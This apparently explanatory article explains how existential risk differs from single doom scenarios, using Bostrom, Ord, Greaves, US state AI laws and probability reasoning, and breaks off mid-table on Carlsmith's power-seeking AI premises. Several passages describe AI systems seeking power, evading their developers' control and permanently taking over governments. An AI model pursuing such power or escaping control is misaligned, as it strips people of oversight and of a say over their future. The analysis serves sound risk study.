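# Single doom scenarios and existential risk: how catastrophes are misclassified and exaggerated, and how to classify them

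## What an existential risk is and how it differs from one doom scenario

An existential risk is a chance that humanity will die out, or will survive but permanently lose most of its prospects. Researchers, mostly in philosophy and the study of very large disasters, have used the term in this sense since 2002. They apply it to dangers such as asteroid impacts, pandemics, nuclear war, climate change and artificial intelligence (AI). In everyday use, some people apply the term to any disaster with a huge death toll, and others apply it to one imagined event, such as a nuclear war or a machine takeover, as though that event were the whole danger. Both habits lead people to overestimate the danger in some cases and underestimate it in others.

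In *Existential Risks*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2002) reserved the term "existential risk" for a risk whose bad outcome would "either annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life or permanently and drastically curtail its potential". He sorted risks by scope and intensity. Scope is whether a risk threatens a single person, a local group or everyone. Intensity is whether the harm is endurable, meaning the victims can recover from it or find ways to live with it, or terminal, meaning it kills them or cripples them irreversibly. A genocide is local and terminal, while a deep worldwide recession is global and endurable. Existential risks are global and terminal. "Endurable" is a technical term here, and Bostrom applied it even to a conventional world war and a Nazi-style empire lasting a decade, because humanity could eventually recover from either.

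In *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority*, Bostrom (2013) restated the definition to cover the "premature" extinction of Earth-originating intelligent life and the lasting destruction of its potential for "desirable" development. "Premature" excludes an extinction that comes only when the universe can no longer support life. Because the lost development must be "desirable," the definition also includes futures where civilization grows rich and powerful but still goes badly wrong. Both versions require the loss to be permanent, a condition people tend to drop when they use the term casually.

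### Hazard, scenario and end state

A doom claim about nuclear war can confuse a hazard, a scenario and an end state. The war is a hazard, the thing that starts the harm. "War, then famine, then the last survivors die" is a scenario, one sequence of events that begins with the hazard. Extinction is an end state, the condition of humanity after the scenario ends. Someone who says that nuclear war is the end of humanity has named a hazard and an end state but left out the scenario that would have to connect them.

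Risk analysts have long distinguished a hazard from the risk it poses, which also depends on the safeguards against it. Kaplan and Garrick (1981), in *On The Quantitative Definition of Risk*, used the ocean as an example. The ocean is a hazard to anyone who wants to cross it, but the risk is great in a rowboat and small on a large liner.

In the nuclear case a good deal stands between them, and researchers disagree about it. Burning cities could send smoke into the upper atmosphere, dim the sunlight for years and ruin harvests, an effect that climate scientists call nuclear winter. In a review of the research, ÓhÉigeartaigh (2025), in *Extinction of the human species*, cites one team's estimate that more than 2 billion people could die after a war between India and Pakistan, and more than 5 billion after one between Russia and the United States. Another team expects less soot and a milder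 outcome. The world has about 8 billion people, so even the higher estimate leaves something like 3 billion alive, and ÓhÉigeartaigh thinks a nuclear war unlikely to cause extinction directly. What becomes of the survivors then decides the end state, as these invented scenarios illustrate:

| Scenario beginning with a nuclear war | End state | Existential catastrophe? |
|---|---|---|
| Famine kills billions, and the survivors rebuild over some centuries | Recovery from a global catastrophe | No |
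| Famine kills billions, and the survivors live on but never rebuild | Unrecoverable collapse | Yes |
| One power emerges on top and imposes a brutal worldwide regime that nobody can ever overthrow | Permanent dystopia | Yes |
| Famine kills billions, and the remaining people later die out | Extinction | Yes |

### Three kinds of existential catastrophe

The three end states marked "yes" follow a classification by the philosopher Toby Ord (2020), in *The precipice*. He distinguishes them by what humanity would be locked into. Extinction leaves a world with no people, unrecoverable collapse leaves people without civilization, and permanent dystopia leaves a civilization in a terrible form with little or no value. In an interview with Andy Fitch, Ord gave examples of the last two. A catastrophe might damage the environment so badly that the survivors could never rebuild and would live as foragers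 from then on. Or a totalitarian regime might gain global power and hold people in what he called a "world in chains".

A scenario must meet strict conditions to fit any of these descriptions. Bostrom points out that one might expect people to rebuild civilization eventually, even after a nuclear war had completely destroyed it. Anyone who predicts unrecoverable collapse therefore needs to explain why recovery would fail. In Ord's example of the foragers, the ruined environment prevents recovery. Many doom stories describe the collapse without explaining why it would be permanent.

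Another end state, discussed mainly in relation to AI, is permanent disempowerment, in which people survive but humanity loses its say over its future for good. Some versions would plainly be dystopias, but others are harder to classify because people might live comfortably under them.

### The wider category of global catastrophe

Most disasters that people call existential belong to a broader class. *Global Catastrophic Risks* (Bostrom and Cirkovic, 2008) uses "global catastrophic risk" loosely, for a risk that could seriously damage human well-being on a global scale. Existential risks are an especially severe subset. Bostrom and Cirkovic don't set an exact threshold, but they would count an influenza pandemic with 10 million deaths as a global catastrophe. They note that such catastrophes have happened many times. Humanity survived and kept growing after every one on their partial list,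 which includes the Black Death, the Taiping Rebellion, the Spanish flu, both world wars and the famine of China's Great Leap Forward.

A larger death toll does not by itself turn a global catastrophe into an existential one. In 2002 Bostrom gave a nuclear exchange between India and Pakistan as an example of a war that is not an existential risk, reasoning that it would not permanently thwart humanity's potential. An estimate of 2 billion deaths makes that war far worse than most readers in 2002 would have imagined, but it does not show that the loss would be permanent. The classification stands unless someone can explain why the survivors would never recover.

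The philosopher Derek Parfit drew the same distinction in a thought experiment, quoted by Bostrom, that compares peace, a nuclear war that kills 99 percent of the world's people, and one that kills everyone. Parfit believed that most people see the biggest difference between peace and the 99 percent war. He thought the difference between 99 and 100 percent was much greater, because the Earth may stay habitable for another billion years and only the surviving 1 percent could continue human history. One can disagree with him about how much worse the second difference is and still accept the classification. The 99 percent war would be close to the worst global catastrophe anyone could describe, but it would be an existential catastrophe only if the remaining 80 million or so people never recovered.

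### Why extinction is not a synonym

Bostrom observed in 2013 that most discussion of existential risk had dealt with extinction alone. Extinction is the clearest case, but treating the two as the same leaves out some existential risks and includes some outcomes that are not existential catastrophes.

Some existential catastrophes leave people alive. Cotton-Barratt and Ord (2015), in *Existential Risk and Existential Hope*, imagine a totalitarian regime that takes control of the Earth and uses mass surveillance to make rebellion impossible. It lasts for thousands of years, until a supervolcano stops agriculture for decades and everyone dies. They date the existential catastrophe to the takeover rather than the extinction, because humanity lost its future at that point and something was bound to wipe it out eventually. Greaves (2023), in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, gives another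 example, in which extreme climate change permanently reduces the number of people the Earth can support but doesn't bring about extinction any sooner.

Some extinctions are not existential catastrophes. Humanity will die out eventually, if only because the universe will run down, and Greaves argues that an extinction as late as physics permits would not be a catastrophe in any sense that matters for decisions. *Homo sapiens* could also go extinct by slowly evolving into another species with the same capacities for thought and feeling, which would not necessarily be a catastrophe either.

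Specialists sometimes deliberately use "existential risk" and "extinction risk" interchangeably. ÓhÉigeartaigh does so after stating that his review covers only existential risks that involve extinction. This is harmless within the review, but a sentence quoted elsewhere can mislead readers who don't know about that restriction. Cotton-Barratt and Ord advise saying "extinction risk" whenever one means extinction.

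A smaller mistake is to confuse the risk with the catastrophe. A post written for the research group Convergence Analysis cites a model in which Millett and Snyder-Beattie gave each pandemic of a certain type a one in ten thousand chance of "causing an existential risk". Taken literally, this makes little sense, because any global pandemic has at least a minute chance of ending humanity. They presumably meant the chance of causing an existential catastrophe.

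### One scenario and the total

"Existential risk", used without naming a cause, means the probability that at least one of many possible scenarios happens and ends in an existential catastrophe. A particular doom event is just one of those scenarios. "Existential risk from nuclear war" covers all the scenarios that begin with nuclear war, and only those.

Kaplan and Garrick give this idea a formal shape. A risk analyst asks what can go wrong, how likely it is, and how bad the consequences would be. The answers for each scenario form a triplet (*s*, *p*, *x*) of scenario, probability and damage, and the risk is the complete set of triplets:

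*R* = {(*sᵢ*, *pᵢ*, *xᵢ*)}, for *i* = 1, 2, …, *N*

Adding up the scenarios' probabilities from the most damaging to the least gives, at each point, the probability of damage at least that severe. The sum down to the threshold for existential catastrophe is the total existential risk. Simple addition works because Kaplan and Garrick define their scenarios so that no event belongs to more than one. If scenarios overlapped, adding their probabilities would count some events twice. Paté-Cornell (2025), in *Quantitative Risk Analysis*, still characterizes risk by the probabilities and consequences of scenarios.

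No such list is complete. Critics of the Reactor Safety Study, an American assessment of nuclear power plants, worried about the accidents its analysts had not thought of. Kaplan and Garrick responded by adding a line labelled "other" to the list and asking what probability to assign it. Bostrom's list of sudden extinction scenarios similarly includes an entry for "something unforeseen".

Some existential risk also comes from conditions that would not end humanity by themselves. Ord told Fitch that researchers tend to divide existential risks into separate categories, such as asteroids and pandemics, and that this hides factors that raise the danger across several of them. His example was war between great powers. He guessed that ruling it out for the coming century would remove perhaps a tenth of all existential risk.

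So an estimate of the total risk is little guide to the probability of any single event. Bostrom wrote in 2013 that estimates of 10 to 20 percent for the century were fairly typical among people who had studied the question, though they relied heavily on subjective judgment. Those estimates covered all existential risks combined, not just a plague or a robot uprising. Likewise, an estimate for one scenario doesn't give the total. *Will AI end everything*, a talk about estimating the danger from AI, examines only the scenario in which bad AI agents come to control the future, and notes that an overall guess would have to include other considerations.

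### Two opposite errors

People who confuse an existential risk with one doom scenario can give a single vivid scenario as much weight as all the scenarios the risk covers. They can also dismiss all of those scenarios because someone has refuted one.

The first error exaggerates one danger and usually hides others. Bostrom and Cirkovic warn that if we study risks one at a time, we may fixate on the one or two that currently get the most attention and neglect some that are worse or easier to reduce. They add that a precaution can work against one of these prominent dangers but create new hazards that increase overall risk.

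The atomic bomb is an example of the second error. Before the first test, some people feared that the explosion might ignite the atmosphere. We now know that this was physically impossible. But ignition was only one scenario, and anyone who concluded from its impossibility that nuclear weapons posed no existential risk would have been badly misled. The United States and the Soviet Union went on to build arsenals that Bostrom considers a much greater existential risk than the test had been.

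Refuting a scenario removes its share from the total risk, so the total should fall a long way if that scenario held most of the probability. A believer in doom can't justify an arbitrary estimate by appealing to dangers nobody has thought of. Kaplan and Garrick want evidence for this "other" category just as they do for identified scenarios, and they count the fact that no such scenario has happened yet as evidence. For extinction, that fact is weaker evidence than it looks because, as Bostrom and Cirkovic point out, we were bound to find ourselves on a planet that had escaped destruction, whether such disasters are common or rare.

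According to *The precipice*, existential risk was a highly influential idea in the twentieth century, but because one danger dominated, people debated it in terms of nuclear war, and philosophers wrote about "nuclear ethics". When the Cold War ended and that danger shrank, the debate faded, although the general question of existential risk remained unsettled.

### The order of the work

A reader can avoid both errors by checking a doom claim in a fixed order. The first step is to identify the outcome, because "the end of humanity" may mean extinction, a collapse, or a disaster that most people would survive. The second is to establish whether the claim concerns one scenario or the total risk. If it concerns one scenario, the reader traces the steps from the hazard to the end state and looks for missing ones. The probability comes next, since nobody can judge it without knowing which outcome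 it refers to. The reader then compares the claim with its original source, in case the outcome or the number changed in retelling. Choosing a response comes last, because a survivable disaster may need a quite different response from a permanent one.

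## Establishing which outcome a doom claim describes

A reader can usually tell which outcome a prediction of doom describes by asking how many people would die, over what period, whether the survivors could rebuild, who would decide humanity's course afterwards, and whether the loss would be permanent.

A death toll alone establishes the outcome only when everyone dies, although some surveys also count fewer than 5,000 survivors as extinction. "Billions would die" could describe several end states. The period over which the deaths occur also matters. Ten million deaths in one year would be a sudden global disaster, but ten million over a century would average 100,000 a year, which is fewer than road accidents kill. The questions about rebuilding and control are needed because a death toll can't distinguish every end state. People may lose their say over the future even if nobody dies. Whether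 an outcome is permanent is the hardest question to answer.

Suppose a politician calls a cyberattack on the power grid an existential threat. Thousands of people might die over some weeks, but engineers would restore the grid, the same government would stay in charge, and the country would recover. That outcome is a national disaster. If the politician means that the attack might set off a nuclear war, that outcome needs to be classified separately.

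### Where researchers and legislators set the threshold

The word "catastrophic" has several official and semi-official thresholds, which differ widely. The forum post *Venn diagrams of existential, global, and suffering catastrophes* quotes Bostrom and Cirkovic, who counted a disaster as a global catastrophe if it caused 10 million deaths or 10 trillion dollars in economic losses. They did not count one that caused 10,000 deaths or 10 billion dollars in damage, such as a major earthquake, and they left everything in between vague.

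Other researchers use a higher threshold. *Democratising Risk* (Cremer and Kemp, 2021) notes that definitions of a global catastrophe vary but tend to involve a large worldwide loss of life, such as 10 percent of the population. The Global Challenges Foundation, a Swedish nonprofit, has used that figure, which is now about 800 million people, or 80 times Bostrom and Cirkovic's benchmark.

The Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act of 2022 defines its risk terms without numbers. "Existential risk" means the potential for an outcome that would result in human extinction, which excludes permanent dystopia and unrecoverable collapse. "Global catastrophic risk" means the risk of events that could significantly harm civilization, or set it back, on a global scale. The combined term "global catastrophic and existential threats" is much looser, covering threats that may destroy critical infrastructure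 *or* significantly harm civilization. Read literally, it could include a danger to infrastructure alone, despite the word "existential".

The lowest thresholds are in state laws on "frontier" AI models, meaning those that developers train with the most computing power. California's SB 53, enacted in September 2025, defines a "catastrophic risk" as a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's model will materially contribute to a certain amount of harm in a single incident. The harm must be death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or more than 1 billion dollars in property damage. According to the text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), the model must also do one of the following:

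- give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- carry out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, without meaningful human oversight
- evade the control of its developer or user

The New York State Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* uses the same threshold and adds that a fall in share value doesn't count as property damage. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version on March 27, 2026, according to Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* (2026), and it takes effect on January 1, 2027. An Illinois law that takes effect the same day has a nearly identical definition, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). A federal bill to limit such state laws was still pending in late November 2026. Broadband Breakfast's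 *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) describes a rewrite of the bill that would let stronger state laws remain in force.

| Term and who uses it | Minimum harm | Share of the world's people |
|---|---|---|
| "Catastrophic risk", California SB 53 | More than 50 people dead or seriously injured, or over $1 billion in property damage, in one incident | 0.0000006% |
| "Catastrophic risk", New York RAISE Act | The same, with losses in share value excluded | 0.0000006% |
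| Global catastrophe, Bostrom and Cirkovic | 10 million deaths or $10 trillion in losses clearly qualify | 0.1% |
| Global catastrophe, Global Challenges Foundation | 10% of the population, about 800 million deaths | 10% |
| "Global catastrophic risk", federal act of 2022 | Significant harm or setback to civilization worldwide | No figure |
| "Existential risk", federal act of 2022 | Human extinction | 100% |

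Fifty people are one in 160 million of the world's population. A disaster that killed 10,000 people would exceed the states' threshold 200 times over, but Bostrom and Cirkovic wouldn't call it a global catastrophe. Serious injuries to 51 people would also meet the states' threshold, as would a cyberattack that hurt no one but caused more than a billion dollars in property damage.

The state laws' thresholds suit their purpose, which is to decide when a company must plan for a danger and report on it. A threshold of 800 million deaths would have been useless for that. Legislators also changed the thresholds. In an early analysis of SB 53, the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee put the figure at more than 100 deaths. New York's act, as Hochul first signed it in December 2025, concerned "critical harm" to 100 or more people, according to Mondaq's *New York's RAISE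 Act*.

A company that assesses "catastrophic risk" under these laws is therefore assessing harms that begin at 51 casualties. The definition has no upper limit, so the assessment may extend to human extinction, but readers can't tell from the term alone whether it does.

### Judging an event before or after it happens

Someone who reserves the term "existential catastrophe" for the very worst outcomes still has to decide when to judge them. Greaves sets out two main options. One is to judge afterwards, by whether an event caused the loss of a large fraction of the value of humanity's future. The other is to judge beforehand, by whether the event causes the loss of a large fraction of the future's *expected* value, the average value of all possible futures weighted by their probabilities.

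The first option sounds more natural, but nobody can apply it with certainty in time to be useful. A worldwide dictatorship may look permanent and still fall. The option also has odd results. Greaves imagines that she helps somebody across the road, which alters who is later born and so leads, a century on, to a permanent totalitarian takeover. Looking back, her good deed brought about the loss of most of humanity's future, but it seems strange to call it an existential catastrophe. She thinks one could live with that result. She nevertheless prefers the second option, which in simplified notation makes an event *C* an existential catastrophe if

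*E*(*V*) − *E*(*V* if *C*) > *α* × [*E*(*V*) − *E*(*V* if *X*)]

Here *V* is the value of the future, *X* is the immediate, painless extinction of humanity, and *α* is the fraction of the loss from *X* that the event must cause. Greaves suggests 90 percent for *α*, but says 50 percent would also be reasonable. She thinks the number should be vague because the concept is vague.

The "if" in the formula refers to what *C* would cause, not what the news of *C* would reveal. Greaves shows the difference with a case called *Secret lock-in*. A dictatorship takes over the world, and advanced AI makes it impossible to overthrow, but only the inner circle knows this, so everyone else remains hopeful. If they found out, their expectations would collapse, but the discovery would only be evidence of a catastrophe that had already happened at the takeover.

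Bostrom and Ord define existential catastrophe by the loss of humanity's potential. Whether this differs from a loss of expected value depends on what "potential" means. It could mean the value of the best future still possible. Greaves rejects this reading because of a case she calls *Dictatorship with narrow escape hatch*, in which a global regime will very probably last until humanity dies out, but its opponents have about a 1 percent chance of overthrowing it. The best future remains possible, so on this reading humanity has kept its potential. But if humanity's future had an expected value of 100 before the takeover, and a future under the regime would be worth 0, the same as extinction, then the takeover cuts the expected value to about 1. Greaves concludes that "potential", sensibly understood, amounts to expected value.

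Her own definition adds that the loss must be permanent, which excludes catastrophes that could destroy as much value as an extinction but leave the rest of humanity's future unharmed. In her deliberately unrealistic example, a sadist creates an astronomical number of people this century, all of whom are tortured throughout their lives, and then everything returns to normal.

### Whose idea of a good future

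These definitions all rely on somebody's view of what makes a future good. Cremer and Kemp object to this and trace the leading definitions to what they call the techno-utopian approach, which combines three beliefs. Transhumanists see value in people using technology to become more than human. Total utilitarians want the largest possible sum of well-being. Strong longtermists hold that, at least in some situations, we should choose whatever has the best expected effects on the far future. Beard and Torres give a similar history in *Ripples on the Great Sea of Life*, where they say the field began with an explicitly transhumanist and techno-utopian worldview and a second wave grew out of longtermism.

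In a 2013 article, Bostrom counted a permanent failure to reach technological maturity as one kind of existential catastrophe. Technological maturity is roughly the highest feasible level of economic productivity and control over nature. Cremer and Kemp point out that this puts a nuclear war that wipes out humanity in the same category as a billion years in which people live sustainably and fairly without major technological progress. They suspect few people would accept the comparison.

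Ord leaves "potential" undefined because he wants humanity to reach safety first and then work out what its potential is in a "Long Reflection". Cremer and Kemp reply that nobody can identify the threats to our potential without some idea of what it is. They also ask why people who mainly value virtue, freedom or equality should count a permanent return to life without agriculture as ruin. They find the definitions too vague for a risk assessment that others could repeat, because nobody has settled how much potential must be lost, or how likely it must be that the loss will last.

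Cremer and Kemp accept that almost nobody would want to live in a nuclear winter, and that an asteroid strike might rule out many futures that people with quite different views would consider good. Extinction is the easiest point of agreement. They therefore recommend studying the causes of extinction and global catastrophe separately from the ethics of which futures are worth having. ÓhÉigeartaigh does roughly this when he limits his review to "what could kill everyone, and how likely is it to happen?"

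Greaves would keep the value-laden concept and use it to pick out events that deserve attention, such as a lock-in involving AI. Scientists could then analyze those events in more neutral terms. Limiting the definition to extinction wouldn't remove ethical disagreement, because some philosophers think an early extinction might be good on balance, given the harm humans do to other species.

Cremer and Kemp's objection is strong against counting stagnation as a catastrophe, but much weaker against counting extinction. A reader can address it by describing the end state in words that people with different values could accept before deciding how bad it is. For example, the reader could write "people survive, but never farm again" before judging whether that outcome means "humanity's potential is destroyed."

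Torres has proposed fitting the definition to the audience, with "human extinction or civilizational collapse" for the public and "a significant loss of expected value" for academics, among whom it may do more to establish the subject as a legitimate field. The public version is easier to grasp, but claims made for one audience also reach others. "Extinction or collapse" excludes a permanent dictatorship and includes a collapse from which people recover after a few centuries. If a researcher estimates the chance of losing most of the future's expected value and a journalist reprints the number as the chance of extinction or collapse, the number may be too high or too low. Similarly, Cremer and Kemp complain that the media repeatedly present Ord's estimate of a 1 in 6 chance of existential catastrophe as the chance of extinction.

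### When 99 percent die and the survivors recover

Suppose the 80 million survivors of Parfit's 99 percent war rebuild civilization over centuries, and their descendants decide humanity's future. The war would not have been an existential catastrophe, because humanity would have regained its prospects.

The survivors of the first winter could not have known that. Suppose they have a 95 percent chance of recovering, and that failing to recover would destroy the whole value of the future. By Greaves's formula, the war has destroyed 5 percent of expected value, far too little to make it existential. If the chance of recovery is 40 percent, the war has destroyed 60 percent, which makes it an existential catastrophe if *α* is 50 percent but not if *α* is 90 percent. These probabilities are invented, but whether the war counts as existential does depend on the survivors' chance of recovery.

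If the survivors recover against such odds, the early verdict may still have been correct. Greaves suggests describing a lucky escape from the dictatorship in her example as an existential catastrophe followed by an "existential eucatastrophe". Cotton-Barratt and Ord use that term for an event that raises the expected value of the future as much as a catastrophe lowers it. One could describe the survivors' recovery the same way. Two people may therefore agree on every fact about the war but disagree about the label, because one is judging by the outcome and the other by the odds.

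Cremer and Kemp doubt that anyone can neatly separate existential catastrophes from other global ones. Economists struggle to forecast national income even a year ahead, and Cremer and Kemp consider whether a single catastrophe could change humanity's whole course to be one of history's great unanswered questions. They are right that any estimate of the chance of recovery should have a wide margin of error. But recovery and extinction are still different outcomes, however hard it is to predict which will follow.

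### When nobody dies but humanity loses control for good

Suppose an AI system permanently takes control of every government and army without killing or injuring anyone, and people keep their homes, work and food. Someone who looked only at deaths and the need for rebuilding would find no change. To identify this outcome, they would have to ask who is in control and whether that control is permanent.

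This outcome does not meet most of the thresholds. It falls short of Bostrom and Cirkovic's benchmarks because it causes no surge of deaths and no great economic loss. *Venn diagrams of existential, global, and suffering catastrophes* makes the general point that some existential catastrophes would not be global catastrophes by that definition. The clearest examples are what Ord calls desired dystopias, which many of their inhabitants favor. In a world that locks in a single fundamentalist religion, for example, possibly nobody would recognize that anything had gone wrong.

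The American laws don't classify this outcome any better. In California and New York, an AI model that evades its developer's control is a "catastrophic risk" only if the incident could also cause the required casualties or property damage. The takeover isn't an "existential risk" under the federal act either, because humanity doesn't go extinct. A reader who relied on the legal terms would classify an incident with 51 serious injuries as a catastrophe but might find no term for the takeover.

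This outcome is called permanent disempowerment. Whether it is also an existential catastrophe depends on one's values, because people in this case live well. Someone who sees self-government as a large part of what makes a future worth having would say that humanity has lost most of its prospects, while someone who counts only well-being might see little loss. Greaves, writing from an impartial point of view, allows that even replacing humans with another kind of being need not be a catastrophe if the successors are intelligent and capable of feeling.

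The absence of deaths isn't a reason to dismiss this outcome, but calling it permanent requires some account of what would stop people from regaining control in a hundred years, or in ten thousand. The inhabitants in *Secret lock-in* can't tell whether their situation will last, and a forecaster working years in advance knows even less.

### When "existential" refers to something other than humanity

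In ordinary English, an existential threat can be a threat to the existence of anything. A newspaper owner who calls AI an existential threat probably means that newspapers may go out of business. A politician who calls a trade deal an existential threat to farming communities means that their way of life may disappear. Both uses are correct, but the phrase misleads when someone else repeats it as evidence about human survival.

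The simplest check is to ask what would cease to exist. Humanity would survive the end of a company, an industry, a way of life or a country. A country's destruction could be a total loss for its people, and in Bostrom's scheme it would be terminal but local.

Details of the claim can also indicate which outcome it describes. An estimate of recovery time is hard to reconcile with a permanent loss. An estimate of the cost of the damage implies that there will still be an economy. The phrase "the end of the world as we know it" allows for people to survive in a different world.

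A news report can mislabel an outcome without saying anything false. In June 2026, two members of Congress released a draft of the federal AI bill. Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026) reported that large developers would have to identify the thresholds at which a model could pose "existential or large-scale harms". According to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026), the draft defined catastrophic risk much as California does, starting at death or serious injury to more than 50 people or more than a billion dollars in property damage. The Tech Times wording is accurate because of the "or", but a reader who remembered only "existential" would think the rule was about human extinction, when it would start to apply at 51 deaths or serious injuries.

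## Separating the chance of one scenario from the total risk

Once the outcome of a doom claim is clear, the reader needs to know whether the claim's probability covers one scenario or the total risk, because the two can differ greatly. Someone can believe without contradiction that a particular engineered virus has a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing extinction and that extinction from any cause has a 1 in 20 chance. The probabilities of the steps within a scenario multiply, while the probabilities of separate scenarios add up, within limits.

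### Multiplying the steps of one scenario

A scenario happens only if all its steps happen, so its probability is a product:

*P*(*A₁* and *A₂* and … and *Aₙ*) = *P*(*A₁*) × *P*(*A₂* given *A₁*) × … × *P*(*Aₙ* given all the earlier steps)

Suppose a scenario has six steps, and each has an 80 percent chance of happening once the earlier ones have happened. The chance of all six happening is 0.8⁶, or about 26 percent. It would be 74 percent if each step had a 95 percent chance, and 1.6 percent if each had a 50 percent chance. A scenario also can't be more likely than its least likely step, so if one step has a 1 percent chance, the whole scenario has at most a 1 percent chance.

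The word "given" matters because steps are often correlated. Suppose a country has a 50 percent chance of a failed harvest and a 50 percent chance of losing its government. Multiplying the two gives a 25 percent chance of both. But if the government has a 90 percent chance of falling given a failed harvest, the chance of both is 45 percent.

### Adding up several scenarios

The chance that at least one of several scenarios occurs can't be lower than the chance of the likeliest one, or higher than the sum of them all:

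largest *pᵢ* ≤ *P*(at least one) ≤ *p₁* + *p₂* + … + *pₙ*

Where the total falls between these limits depends on how the scenarios are related. Here are the results for ten scenarios that each have a 0.5 percent chance:

| Relation between the ten scenarios | Chance that at least one occurs |
|---|---|
| No two can both occur | 5% |
| Each occurs or not regardless of the others | 4.9% |
| All need the same first step, which has a 20% chance, and are independent after that | 4.5% |
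| All occur together or not at all | 0.5% |

With probabilities this small, the total risk is nearly the same whether the scenarios are mutually exclusive or independent, but it is much lower if they always occur together. With larger probabilities, simple addition no longer works. Ten independent scenarios at 30 percent each add up to 300 percent, but the chance that at least one occurs is 97 percent.

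Kaplan and Garrick's simple addition of scenario probabilities works well for extinction. Extinction can happen only once, so an analyst can assign each possible extinction to the scenario that completes it.

The total risk depends on how likely each scenario is, so a long list of scenarios is not evidence that the total is high. The economists Growiec and Prettner (2026) write in *The Economics of p(doom)* that there is only one way to give an AI the right goals and multiple ways to get them wrong. There are also many ways to get the landing of an airliner wrong, but nearly all airliners land safely.

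Growiec and Prettner concentrate on scenarios in which AI takes over, and leave out accidents and deliberate misuse by people. They conclude that the total risk from advanced AI must be greater than the risk they analyze.

### Why a detailed story seems likelier than it is

People often break the multiplication rule without noticing. In 1983 the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman published experiments on the conjunction fallacy, the error of judging two things together to be more likely than one of them alone.

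In one experiment, 245 students at the University of British Columbia estimated the chances of various events in the following year. Half of them considered a flood somewhere in North America that would drown more than 1,000 people. The other half considered an earthquake in California that would cause a flood and drown more than 1,000 people. The second event is a special case of the first, so it can't be more probable. Yet the average estimate was 2.2 percent for the flood and 3.1 percent for the earthquake and flood.

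Professionals made the same error. In July 1982, Tversky and Kahneman questioned 115 people at a forecasting congress in Istanbul, most of them working analysts. One group estimated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983, and gave an average of 0.14 percent. Another group estimated the chance of both a Russian invasion of Poland and a suspension of relations, and gave an average of 0.47 percent, more than three times as high.

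Different people answered the two versions, so none of these forecasters contradicted themselves, but people in other experiments did. Tversky and Kahneman asked 103 physicians to rank possible symptoms by probability. One question concerned a woman with blood clots in her lungs, which typically cause shortness of breath and very rarely cause partial paralysis. Most of the physicians ranked "shortness of breath and partial paralysis" above "partial paralysis". Across all the problems of this kind, 91 percent of the answers ranked a combination of symptoms above one of its parts. The physicians hadn't simply misread the question, since 60 of the 62 who were asked said they hadn't taken a listed symptom to be the patient's only one.

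The added detail makes a story more coherent. An earthquake gives the flood a cause, and asking whether an earthquake would cause a flood is easier than estimating the chance that both will happen. Likewise, the doom story "a terrorist group steals a virus, alters it and releases it at six airports" is easier to picture than "a pandemic starts", although each detail makes it less probable.

Tversky and Kahneman noticed a second bias that affects estimates of total risk. People who judge probability by imagining scenarios tend to think an outcome is more likely if it follows from a series of likely steps than if it could come about in many unlikely ways, even when the two are equally probable. They are therefore prone to overestimate the chance of a single catastrophe with a plausible story and to underestimate the combined chance of many obscure ones.

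People make this error less often when they count cases instead of estimating percentages. When Tversky and Kahneman asked students what percentage of men in a health survey had had a heart attack, and what percentage were over 55 *and* had had one, 65 percent gave a higher figure for the second group. When they asked other students how many of 100 men belonged to each group, only 25 percent did so. The share fell to 11 percent among students who first estimated how many of the men were over 55. A reader can treat a doom story the same way by imagining 1,000 possible versions of the coming century and estimating in how many somebody releases an engineered virus, in how many of those it spreads worldwide, and in how many of those nobody survives. Each count can be no larger than the one before it.

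### What happens when people list the possibilities

Each uncertain step added to a chain of events lowers its probability, but listing the different ways an event could happen raises people's estimates of the total. In *Support Theory* (1994), Tversky and his colleague Derek Koehler proposed that people attach probabilities to descriptions of events, so two descriptions of the same event can produce different judgments. "Death from heart disease, cancer or another natural cause" means the same as "death from a natural cause", but people generally judge the itemized version more probable because it reminds them of possibilities or makes them more prominent.

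Tversky and Koehler call this itemizing "unpacking". Their evidence confirms that unpacking an event raises its judged probability, and unpacking its alternatives lowers it. When people judge two alternatives, such as "it will rain" and "it won't", their probabilities add up to 100 percent. With more than two, the probabilities of the parts generally add up to more than the probability of the whole. *The Enhancement Effect in Probability Judgment*, by Koehler, Brenner and Tversky, describes the same pattern for events that can't happen together. People judge the probability of the whole to be less than the sum of the parts, although the two should be equal.

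A later experiment tested the theory on 32 men with experience of planning searches for missing people. They all considered the same fictional case. Those who first went through five ways the missing person could have left the search area gave a higher probability that he was outside it than those who had listed the possibilities inside it.

Unpacking the total risk into separate scenarios can correct an estimate that is too low. A person who hears "existential catastrophe" and thinks only of nuclear war will underestimate the total, and a list that includes pandemics and permanent dictatorship adds what they left out. But unpacking can also inflate the total. Many people find it hard to use numbers much below 1 percent, since 0.01 percent and 0.0001 percent both feel like "almost none". Someone who gives 1 percent to each of 20 remote dangers arrives at 20 percent without any evidence that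 the total is so high.

The effect can also reverse. Psychologists have found that people judge an event less probable when its description lists *unlikely* examples than when it lists none. A campaigner who illustrates a danger with far-fetched scenarios may therefore make it seem less likely.

None of these experiments shows which wording generally gives the better answer. But a reader can check whether the list added a route that the earlier estimate had overlooked or only named routes it already included. It also helps to describe the ways people could survive in as much detail as the ways they could die. Someone who lists ten ways a pandemic could kill everyone should, in fairness, give similar attention to how quarantine, remote islands, natural immunity and vaccines could keep some people alive.

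### Carlsmith's six premises about AI

Two analyses of AI risk show how much an estimate depends on the way the analyst divides up the question. *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2021) considers one family of catastrophes, in which AI systems that make plans and understand how power works seek power in ways their designers never intended. Carlsmith broke this scenario into a chain of premises and gave each one a probability, assuming the earlier ones were true.

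| Premise, by 2070 | Chance given the earlier premises | Running product |
|---|---|---|
| People can afford to build AI systems that plan, understand strategy and outperform the best humans at tasks that bring power | 65% | 65% |
| There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| Systems that would not seek power are much harder to build than systems that would but still look attractive to use | 40% | 21% |
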